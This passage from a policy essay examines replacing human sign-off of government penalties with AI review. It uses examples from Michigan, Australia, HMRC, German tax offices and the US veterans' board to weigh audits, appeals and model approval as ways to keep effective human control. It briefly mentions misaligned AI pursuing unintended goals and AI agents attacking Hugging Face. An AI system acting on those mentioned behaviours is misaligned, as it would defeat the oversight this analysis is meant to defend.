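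Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thinks the first outcome is the more serious danger. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough, he accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once the state no longer needs their work. But he doubts that the people at the top would lose theirs unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what people wanted. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were losing control and would have good reason to stop it. Davidson guesses that a future in which well-aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

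In his reply, *Also very rough response*, Kulveit asks whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, he expects the people nominally in charge to end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve one person, such as a president, the result is closer to a dictatorship, which other people would fight.

Enforcement agencies face a smaller version of that choice. In Australia, an AI reviewer's verdict would have depended on whether it followed the department's guidance or the law. The minister, the agency and parliament might each want the reviewer to follow different instructions, and whoever's instructions it follows gains power over the others.

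### Delegation is nothing new

No tax minister has ever read every tax return. Ministers have always relied on officials they could not watch, and handing the checking to software is in some ways the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, similarly argues that deferring to AI does not necessarily disempower individuals, and that the effect depends on how doing so changes their beliefs, values and actions.

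Kulveit answers with the example of HMRC, the UK tax authority, where the monarch kept formal authority long after real power had moved elsewhere. HMRC descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in the charges and could spend the money. HMRC still collects taxes in His Majesty's name, but he has almost no say in what it charges or where the money goes.

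A commenter objects that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The history shows that formal authority can separate from actual power, but not that rulers fail to notice. Most people are also glad about this case because the power moved to elected politicians, whereas nobody could vote out an AI system that gained it.

People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people lose that ability and every realistic means of regaining it. None of the cases in Michigan, Australia or the UK comes close to meeting this standard. But the standard is meant for the fate of humanity, and an agency that took ten years to regain control would have failed the people it penalised in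 the meantime.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that slows it down, such as protest, political conflict and changing attitudes. In enforcement, for example, Michigan's workers sued, users petitioned Meta over its bans, and HMRC changed its procedure after an outcry. Survey research in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) also suggests that people become more opposed to government AI when they are aware of the risks of delegating to it, such as lost expertise and decisions that are hard to challenge.

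This is a good reason to doubt that the process would finish without opposition. But people resisted in those cases because they could see they had lost money or an account. They would have less to react to if a system worked well for years while the staff who understood it retired.

### What the signature may already hide

Officials who sign off on penalties may often already lack effective authority, although the comparison so far has assumed they have it. When an official approves thousands of penalties a day and automation bias adds to the pressure to agree, the software is already making the decision. Sienicki and Sienicki note that routine approval without real scrutiny protects very little.

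Public descriptions of government AI rarely show whether people are still in charge in practice. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studies Canada's register of government AI systems, about 86% of which are intended for government employees. One of these systems flags concerns in security screening. The register describes the final decision as human-led, which covers only formal authority. To judge effective authority, readers would also need to know how often officers clear someone the system has flagged, and whether they are right to do so.

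The same study finds that many systems turn professional judgement into fixed criteria and workflows, which changes what officials pay attention to even when they still make the decisions. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that inspectors and caseworkers still use their judgement, and that AI reorganises their discretion more than it removes it. But it also cites caseworkers who said that predictive scores drew attention towards "easier" clients.

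If human sign-off is already a formality, removing it could be more honest, because Parliament would know that software was issuing the penalties and could no longer be reassured by an official's name. AI review might even give elected overseers more information than they have now, as Caputo hopes. A parliamentary committee could ask how many bereaved people lost their benefits last month and get an answer the same day. A human bureaucracy might take months to reply, or might never have recorded the reason.

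A parliamentary committee gains power over the agency if it can question the case records directly, using a system the agency doesn't control. If it receives only a summary written by the agency's own AI reviewer, it may know less than a committee that could summon an experienced caseworker. Removing the official who signs off also removes a post that parliament could have strengthened with more time, better information and protection from dismissal.

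### Too slow for machines?

Human sign-off could also weaken people's control, because a regulator that needs a person to approve every step may be too slow to control what it is meant to regulate. METR reports that AI agents began attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11 July 2026, and that about 700 were taking part by that afternoon. If a regulator needed ten minutes of an official's time to approve action against each of 700 accounts, the approvals would take about 117 hours of work.

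The argument is strong for emergencies, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. One official can sign an order that cuts off a service all the agents depend on. Software can also block an account for an hour while a person decides whether to close it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that automated limits can take effect after a warning, before anyone understands the problem. Temporary measures can still do harm, as they did to the families whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended.

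Speed also doesn't justify fining a driver or stopping a parent's benefits without human approval. Neither the driver nor the parent acts as fast as a machine, and the state loses little by taking another week.

### Four signs of effective authority

People's authority over an enforcement system is effective if they can do four things, all of which an outsider can check.

To remain in charge, people need to be able to stop the system soon enough to prevent many of the penalties. At a million penalties a year, an agency that takes four weeks to act on a warning issues about 77,000 more in the meantime. HMRC reacted within weeks, but by then it had opened every enquiry. The useful measure is the time from the first credible warning to the last penalty, which an agency can find by running a drill.

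People can learn of errors from sources the system doesn't control. These include random audits that go back to employers and claimants, staff who can report problems without risking their jobs, and complaints, though few people complain. An error rate that comes only from the AI reviewer is not such a source.

To be in charge, people must be able to change the system's rules, and those changes must take effect in its decisions. Australia failed this test for more than two years, even though officials were still involved in every case. An agency may also find that only the vendor can alter the system, or that nobody knows which instruction produces a given result.

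One test of whether people are still in charge is whether they can run essential enforcement without the AI. Essential enforcement can be fewer than the full million penalties. A road-safety agency might decide that it must always be able to deal with the most dangerous drivers, and a benefits agency that it must be able to restore payments to people in hardship. The agency then needs enough staff who have recently done that work, and records they can read without the AI.

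Applied to the three ways of replacing sign-off, with the figures from the running example, the signs give the following picture:

| Sign | Bulk approval | Review by exception | Full substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop the system | An official can refuse a whole batch, but has little to prompt a refusal | Staff can refuse escalated cases; stopping the rest requires a separate switch | Only someone with access to the switch can stop it |
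| They learn of errors independently | Rarely, because most of what the official knows comes from the AI reviewer | Partly, since staff examine escalated cases but never see the others | Only through complaints, appeals and audits |
| They can change its rules | Depends on the contract and on whether someone compares the software with the law | The same | The same |
| They can work without it | About 1% of cases a year per official | About 7% with seven staff | None, unless the agency keeps trained staff elsewhere |

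Bulk approval may be the weakest of the three in practice, although it appears to involve people the most. If the AI reviewer failed, ten officials could in theory read 10% of the cases, more than the seven people in review by exception could. But they would have spent their days approving lists, and might be as badly prepared as the accountants whose software disappeared.

Review by exception has the advantage of keeping some people in practice, but the files they read are unrepresentative. More than half contain a mistake, so these people may lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. They also never see the errors that the AI reviewer misses.

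Replacing all human sign-off with AI review fails most of the tests unless the agency also pays for people it doesn't need for daily work, such as auditors who contact claimants and a trained team that can take over from the AI. The savings from removing sign-off could fund these staff, but a finance ministry looking for savings might cut them because they approve no penalties and their absence would make no difference on a normal day.

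## Which arrangements could keep human authority without a signature on every case?

If officials don't approve ordinary penalties, a finance ministry will find it harder to cut their jobs when the law gives them other work. They could decide only the severe or discretionary cases, or audit a random sample of cases with the power to halt the system. They could approve the rules and any change to the model, or hear every appeal before a penalty takes effect. Alternatively, the agency could keep human sign-off and issue only as many penalties as its officials can answer for.

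Sign-off lets a person catch errors, make exceptions, and refuse one case or halt all of them, and it makes someone answerable for the decision. Each arrangement keeps some of these functions. In the running example, the AI reviewer escalates 68,500 of a million proposed penalties and passes the other 931,500. The arrangements matter most for the 10,000 people whose penalties are wrong but pass the review.

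### A person for the severe cases

An agency could leave routine fines to AI review and have officials decide any penalty that could ruin someone or that the law leaves to discretion. If 20,000 of the million cases are of this kind, deciding them at an hour each would occupy about 12 officials. An hour is long enough to telephone the person, search a second database and write down reasons, so officials could perform all four functions properly in these cases. Humans would have no role in the other 980,000 cases.

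The procedure also has to put the right question to the official, which Australia's did not do for the 985 unlawful cancellations.

The arrangement is weakest where a severe penalty builds on small ones, as with Australia's demerits and Instagram's strikes. If software issued every demerit and an official decided only the final cancellation, the official would be relying on five decisions that nobody had checked, and would need the time and authority to reopen them.

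A fixed amount is also a poor test of severity, because a $200 fine that is a nuisance to one driver can use up another's food money for the week. An agency could let anyone ask for an official by explaining why the penalty would cause hardship, though people who don't read the notice wouldn't ask.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose auditors draw 2,000 of the 931,500 passed penalties at random and fully re-examine them. At ten minutes each, this takes about 333 hours, a fifth of one official's working year. Since 1.07% of the passed penalties are wrong, the auditors should find about 21 errors. A standard formula gives the uncertainty, where p is the share of wrong penalties and n the number of cases in the sample:

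margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error here is about 0.45 percentage points. In roughly 95 of 100 such audits, the estimate would fall between 0.6% and 1.5%, or between 5,800 and 14,200 wrongful penalties. That is precise enough to show whether the system is failing. If the AI reviewer broke down and passed everything, 5% of the penalties would be wrong and the auditors would find about 100 errors instead of 21.

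The audit directly corrects only those 21 penalties, or 0.2% of the wrongful ones. It can help more people if the errors have a common cause. If 15 of the 21 came from averaged wages, averaging probably caused about 7,000 of the 10,000 wrongful penalties, and the agency could search its records for the others it caused.

Auditors who read only the file would miss many of the errors. If 72% of errors depend on facts outside the file, as with the averaged wages, they would find about six and report an error rate of 0.3%. Auditors also need independent evidence, which usually means contacting an employer or the person penalised. At an hour per case, the audit would take 2,000 hours, still only a little more than one official works in a year.

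The sample may also include too few cases to reveal a fault that affects a small group. It contains about one penalty in 466, so if a fault affected 1,000 travellers from Northern Ireland, the auditors would expect to see two of them. They could draw extra cases from groups where they suspect a problem, and adjust for this when they estimate the overall rate.

An audit also takes time to reveal a change in the error rate. Auditors who review 2,000 cases a year see about 167 a month, and in a normal month they find one or two errors. If the agency halted the system whenever they found five in a month, it would halt it needlessly about once every 28 months. Yet if the error rate tripled, the agency would still miss the change in the first month more than a third of the time. Auditing 2,000 cases every month would largely solve this, but it would take between two and three people if each case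 took ten minutes, or about 15 if each took an hour.

Someone then has to act on the result. Karanicolas recommends that agencies plan in advance for systems to fail, so that they are willing to retire the ones that do. An agency could, for example, set a limit of 2% wrongful penalties. If an audit found a higher rate, the agency would stop issuing new penalties unless a named official published reasons for continuing. This would reverse the default in Michigan and Australia, where penalties continued until someone senior decided to stop them.

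### Random selection in German tax offices

German tax law already combines automated decisions with random human examination. Tax offices have been able to automate assessments fully since 2017, according to University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the German state audit court Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, describes the process. A computer filter checks each income tax return for signs that the state might lose revenue. If it finds none, the taxpayer can receive an assessment without an official reading the return. If it finds any, such as a new type of claim or a large change from the previous year, an official normally checks only the points it flags.

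The law sets four minimum conditions for such a filter:

1. Officials fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected returns.
2. They review the returns that the filter flags.
3. They can pick out other returns for full examination.
4. The tax authorities regularly check whether the filter is achieving its aims.

Taxpayers can also use a free-text field to ask an official to consider something. But they can't find out what the filter looks for, because the authorities keep the technical details secret, as *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* notes.

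Tax offices in Rhineland-Palatinate make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. The state selected 3% of them at random, then reduced this to 2%, the same share as other German states. In the running example, 2% of the passed penalties would be about 18,600 cases, which two people could read at ten minutes per case.

The court of audit examined 488 of the randomly selected assessments from four tax offices and found faults in the handling of 293 (60%). Not all of these led to a wrong tax bill, because the auditors also counted failures to investigate. Officials had sought further information in only one case in five. They had examined the random cases no more thoroughly than cases in which they had to check only a few points. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found similar problems.

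Most of the mistakes benefited the taxpayers, whose bills were about €184,000 too low in some cases and €9,000 too high in others. The poor checks also affected people outside the sample, because the working groups that adjust the filter for the whole country rely largely on the results of the random cases. Careless examination could keep the groups from noticing the filter's faults.

The tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it introduced new training. The court of audit wanted clearer instructions, including that officials should request documents rather than accept a claim merely because it seemed plausible. It also proposed that managers sign off on the random cases. The administration objected that this didn't fit a national signature scheme still in preparation.

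German law also lets a tax office issue an assessment subject to later review if it can't examine the return in time, according to *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The office can change or cancel the assessment as long as it remains subject to review. An agency could issue automated penalties on similar terms, but allow changes only in the person's favour. If an audit later found a fault affecting many penalties, the agency could correct them all, even after the deadline for appeals.

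### A review programme that made no difference

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly for disability. For nearly 15 years, its full-time staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions reversed on appeal.

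*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare those randomly selected for an additional check with those that were not. Random selection made the two groups comparable, unlike the groups in Michigan. The additional check had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit.

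The Board nevertheless told Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) explains that the Board counted errors very leniently. When its reviewers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case still came back to the Board nearly three quarters of the time. That is a good reason to distrust the Board's figure, though it isn't the error rate for all decisions, because veterans are more likely to appeal weak ones, and the court often objects to a poor explanation without deciding that the veteran should have won.

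The researchers think the failure was probably built into the programme, because the Board wanted a high accuracy rate and every error its reviewers found would lower that rate. One of the researchers, David Ames, had previously run the Board's review office. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article, concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

This is strong evidence that an extra layer of review can fail even when skilled people carry it out. The Board's programme had a particular conflict of interest, though, so it doesn't show that review never works. An agency could create the same conflict with an AI reviewer by setting a lenient passing score and then reporting how few penalties failed.

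The Board's random selection at least let outsiders discover the failure. An agency that runs its AI reviewer on every case has no unreviewed cases for comparison unless it sets some aside at random, as Engstrom and Ho propose.

### Approving the rules and the model

One bad rule, like Michigan's wage averaging, can produce thousands of wrongful penalties. An agency could therefore require human sign-off on the rules, the AI reviewer's passing score and any significant change to the model, instead of on each penalty.

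Before approving an update, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same past cases and have people read a sample of the cases where the verdict changed. If the verdict changed in 0.5% of a million cases, or 5,000, reading 500 of them at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours.

Caputo proposes a legal framework for this kind of control in the US. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on for decisions or rules. It would describe the system's role and training data, its error rates for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and plans for monitoring it. It would also log changes, name the people responsible and disclose any vendor limits on inspection. If officials review the system's output, the dossier would show whether they actually use their discretion. Systems that make high-stakes decisions would need more documentation. Courts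 could examine the dossier, and people could point to its gaps when challenging a decision.

Agencies would also have to give notice of "material" model changes and explain their expected effects. A change could be material if it alters the results, the reasons for them, the groups affected or the system's basic design. For example, an updated model might approve the same share of disability claims as before but rely on medical evidence instead of work history. Claimants would then need to know that different evidence matters. Minor updates would not require notice.

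This trigger would probably have missed the Australian failure, because the law changed while the software stayed the same. It might also have missed HMRC's, which began when the agency moved a check to the end of the process. People should therefore have to reapprove a system when the law, the evidence or the surrounding procedure changes, even if the model has not changed.

#### Deference to audit

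Judges usually can't tell whether a model is technically sound, so under Caputo's proposal they would ask whether the agency had audited it properly. If the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, the court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could defeat the presumption by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by expressing general distrust of AI.

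This would give agencies a good reason to pay for audits. But a driver contesting a $200 fine is unlikely to hire an expert to look for flaws in a dossier. Courts could also defer to a poor audit. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had a review office, a random sample and a published accuracy rate, all of which would have looked impressive in a dossier. Caputo's requirement of independent verification protects against this only if the auditor is good.

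Caputo acknowledges other problems. Vendors may resist inspection or make it expensive to switch to a competitor, so he recommends audit rights in contracts and, for some core functions, publicly developed systems. Agencies may use software to disguise political choices, such as how many errors to tolerate, so he would make them explain those choices. He also concedes that it is odd to add procedures in an article about how procedure stifles government, but he argues that one audit can serve many decisions.

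A court that finds a system unlawful must also decide what to do about the system's past decisions. Cancelling all of them could affect millions of people, many of whom the flaw never harmed. Caputo thinks it may often be better to leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the problem, though a court may have to cancel them if the system systematically denied benefits to eligible people. If the decisions imposed penalties, innocent people could keep paying during the repairs. A court could reduce that harm by suspending collection.

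Approving rules and models takes a small team of lawyers, engineers and experienced caseworkers, and slows updates. The arrangement makes a particular person answerable for the system's design. But that person never meets anyone the system penalises, and can make exceptions only by writing them into the rules.

### Who should audit?

Caputo suggests combining audits by units within agencies, external government auditors, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. Internal auditors have easy access to the system, but they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the people who built it. Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, favours independent third parties, like the firms that audit company accounts. A firm that the agency chooses and pays would still have a reason to please it.

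An outside auditor also needs its own data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not verify the accuracy rates of the Board of Veterans' Appeals for two of the four years it examined, because the Board had lost data (*VA Disability Benefits*, 2023). GAO learned more from the appeal court's records, which showed that the court had sent back about 80% of the appealed decisions over three years. In Rhineland-Palatinate, the auditors examined individual cases at the tax offices and found problems that the tax administration's electronic statistics did not show.

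Auditors of automated penalties should be able to draw their own sample from a complete list of cases. If the agency picks the cases, it can leave out the embarrassing ones. Auditors also need the legal power to contact employers, claimants and drivers directly.

The auditors also need a separate budget. At an hour per case and $50 an hour, auditing 2,000 penalties would cost about $100,000 a year, compared with more than $8 million for 100 people to read every case. Even so, an agency may not want to pay for audits that could expose its mistakes. A parliament could fund the auditors directly and have them report to it.

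Good auditors may still be unable to change anything. GAO made four recommendations to the Board, which has since carried out two. The Board now has written procedures for calculating its accuracy rate, and it records whether judges say they will correct the errors its reviewers find. But it rejected a recommendation to study whether its judges decide cases consistently, because it thought the study could threaten their independence. That concern is reasonable where judges have discretion, but less so where they misread the law. If auditors of automated penalties can only make recommendations, someone else must have the duty to stop the system when the auditors report a serious fault.

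### Holding the penalty until someone hears the appeal

An agency could also let AI review settle the initial decision but wait to collect a fine or stop a benefit until a human official has decided any appeal. Anyone who appealed would get a human decision before losing money, and the official could grant exceptions as well as correct errors.

The number of officials needed depends on how many people appeal. If 7% did, as in Michigan, the 931,500 passed penalties would lead to about 65,200 appeals, which would take about 40 officials to hear at an hour each. But if an appeal postpones the penalty, more people have a reason to file one, including people who know they broke the rule. If 20% appealed, the agency would need about 113 officials, more than it would need to read all million files at ten minutes each.

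Waiting has other drawbacks. An agency may struggle to recover benefits it paid during an appeal if the person was ineligible. A platform can't leave an account active for weeks while its owner threatens someone, so it would still need temporary blocks.

The arrangement does nothing for people who never appeal. At the Michigan rate, that would be about 9,300 of the 10,000. People who have done nothing wrong may appeal more often than others, but some will not see the notice, not understand it or be too ill to respond, so appeals can miss the people who most need help.

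In a related argument about US civil courts, where many people have no lawyer, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) argue in *The New Due Process* that courts can't rely on rights alone, since these help only people able to use them. Courts must also design their own processes to be accurate. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* finds a similar weakness in agencies that decide large numbers of cases. These agencies have struggled to become accurate enough, although the Supreme Court assumed in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that giving people procedural rights like those in court would make agencies' decisions more accurate.

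AI could help more people appeal. Caputo suggests a system that explains the decision in plain language, lists the deadlines and tells the person what further evidence would help. If it worked, officials would hear more of the 10,000 cases, but the agency would have to hire more officials.

### Issuing fewer penalties

The agency could instead keep human sign-off and cap the number of penalties. Twenty officials spending ten minutes on each case could review 198,000 of the million proposals a year. If the agency chose those cases at random and the officials caught 90% of the errors, about 1,000 people would receive wrongful penalties, compared with at least 10,000 under AI review. But about 762,000 people who broke the rules would receive no penalty because no official reviewed their cases.

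A cap preserves all four functions of sign-off if officials have enough time for each case. The harm from leaving cases unpursued depends on the offence. Ignoring most phone use by drivers could lead to more deaths, while ignoring small overpayments of benefits would mainly cost money. The agency also has to choose which cases to pursue, and a government could use that choice to target its critics. Selecting cases at random or by the seriousness of the offence would make this harder.

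A temporary cap on case numbers takes much less work. HMRC could have opened 2,000 Child Benefit enquiries instead of 23,794 and waited for the replies. It would probably have learned that more than half of those families should have kept receiving the benefit, and it could then have fixed the process before suspending payments to nearly 22,000 others.

### What a combination would cost

The arrangements cover different functions, as this table shows. The staffing figures use the assumptions above.

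| Arrangement | Catches errors | Allows exceptions | Who answers | What people can stop | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision for severe or discretionary penalties | Only in those cases | In those cases | The official who decides | Any severe penalty | About 12 |
| Random audit with power to halt | Measures errors, but directly corrects few | No | Whoever must act on the audit | The whole system, after a delay | About 1 for 2,000 cases at an hour each |
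| Approval of rules and models | Can prevent shared errors | Only through general rules | The person who approves them | A bad rule or update before it takes effect | A small team |
| Penalty waits for an appeal | Only if someone appeals | For people who appeal | The official who hears the appeal | One penalty at a time | About 40, or 113 if 20% appeal |
| Cap on enforcement | In every case pursued | In every case pursued | The official who signs | Any penalty | 20 for about a fifth of the cases |

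An agency could combine the first four arrangements. It would need the seven people who read escalated cases, 12 for severe penalties, one auditor and 40 for appeals, or about 60 people plus the team that approves the rules. That is fewer than the 100 needed to read every file, and those deciding severe penalties and appeals would have an hour per case instead of ten minutes. But the agency would save at most about 40 posts, compared with 93 if it replaced the 100 reviewers with seven. If 20% of people appealed, the combination would need more staff than reading every file.

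For camera fines, the combination could cost more than the human sign-off it replaces. At twenty seconds per photograph, three or four people could sign off on all one million penalties.
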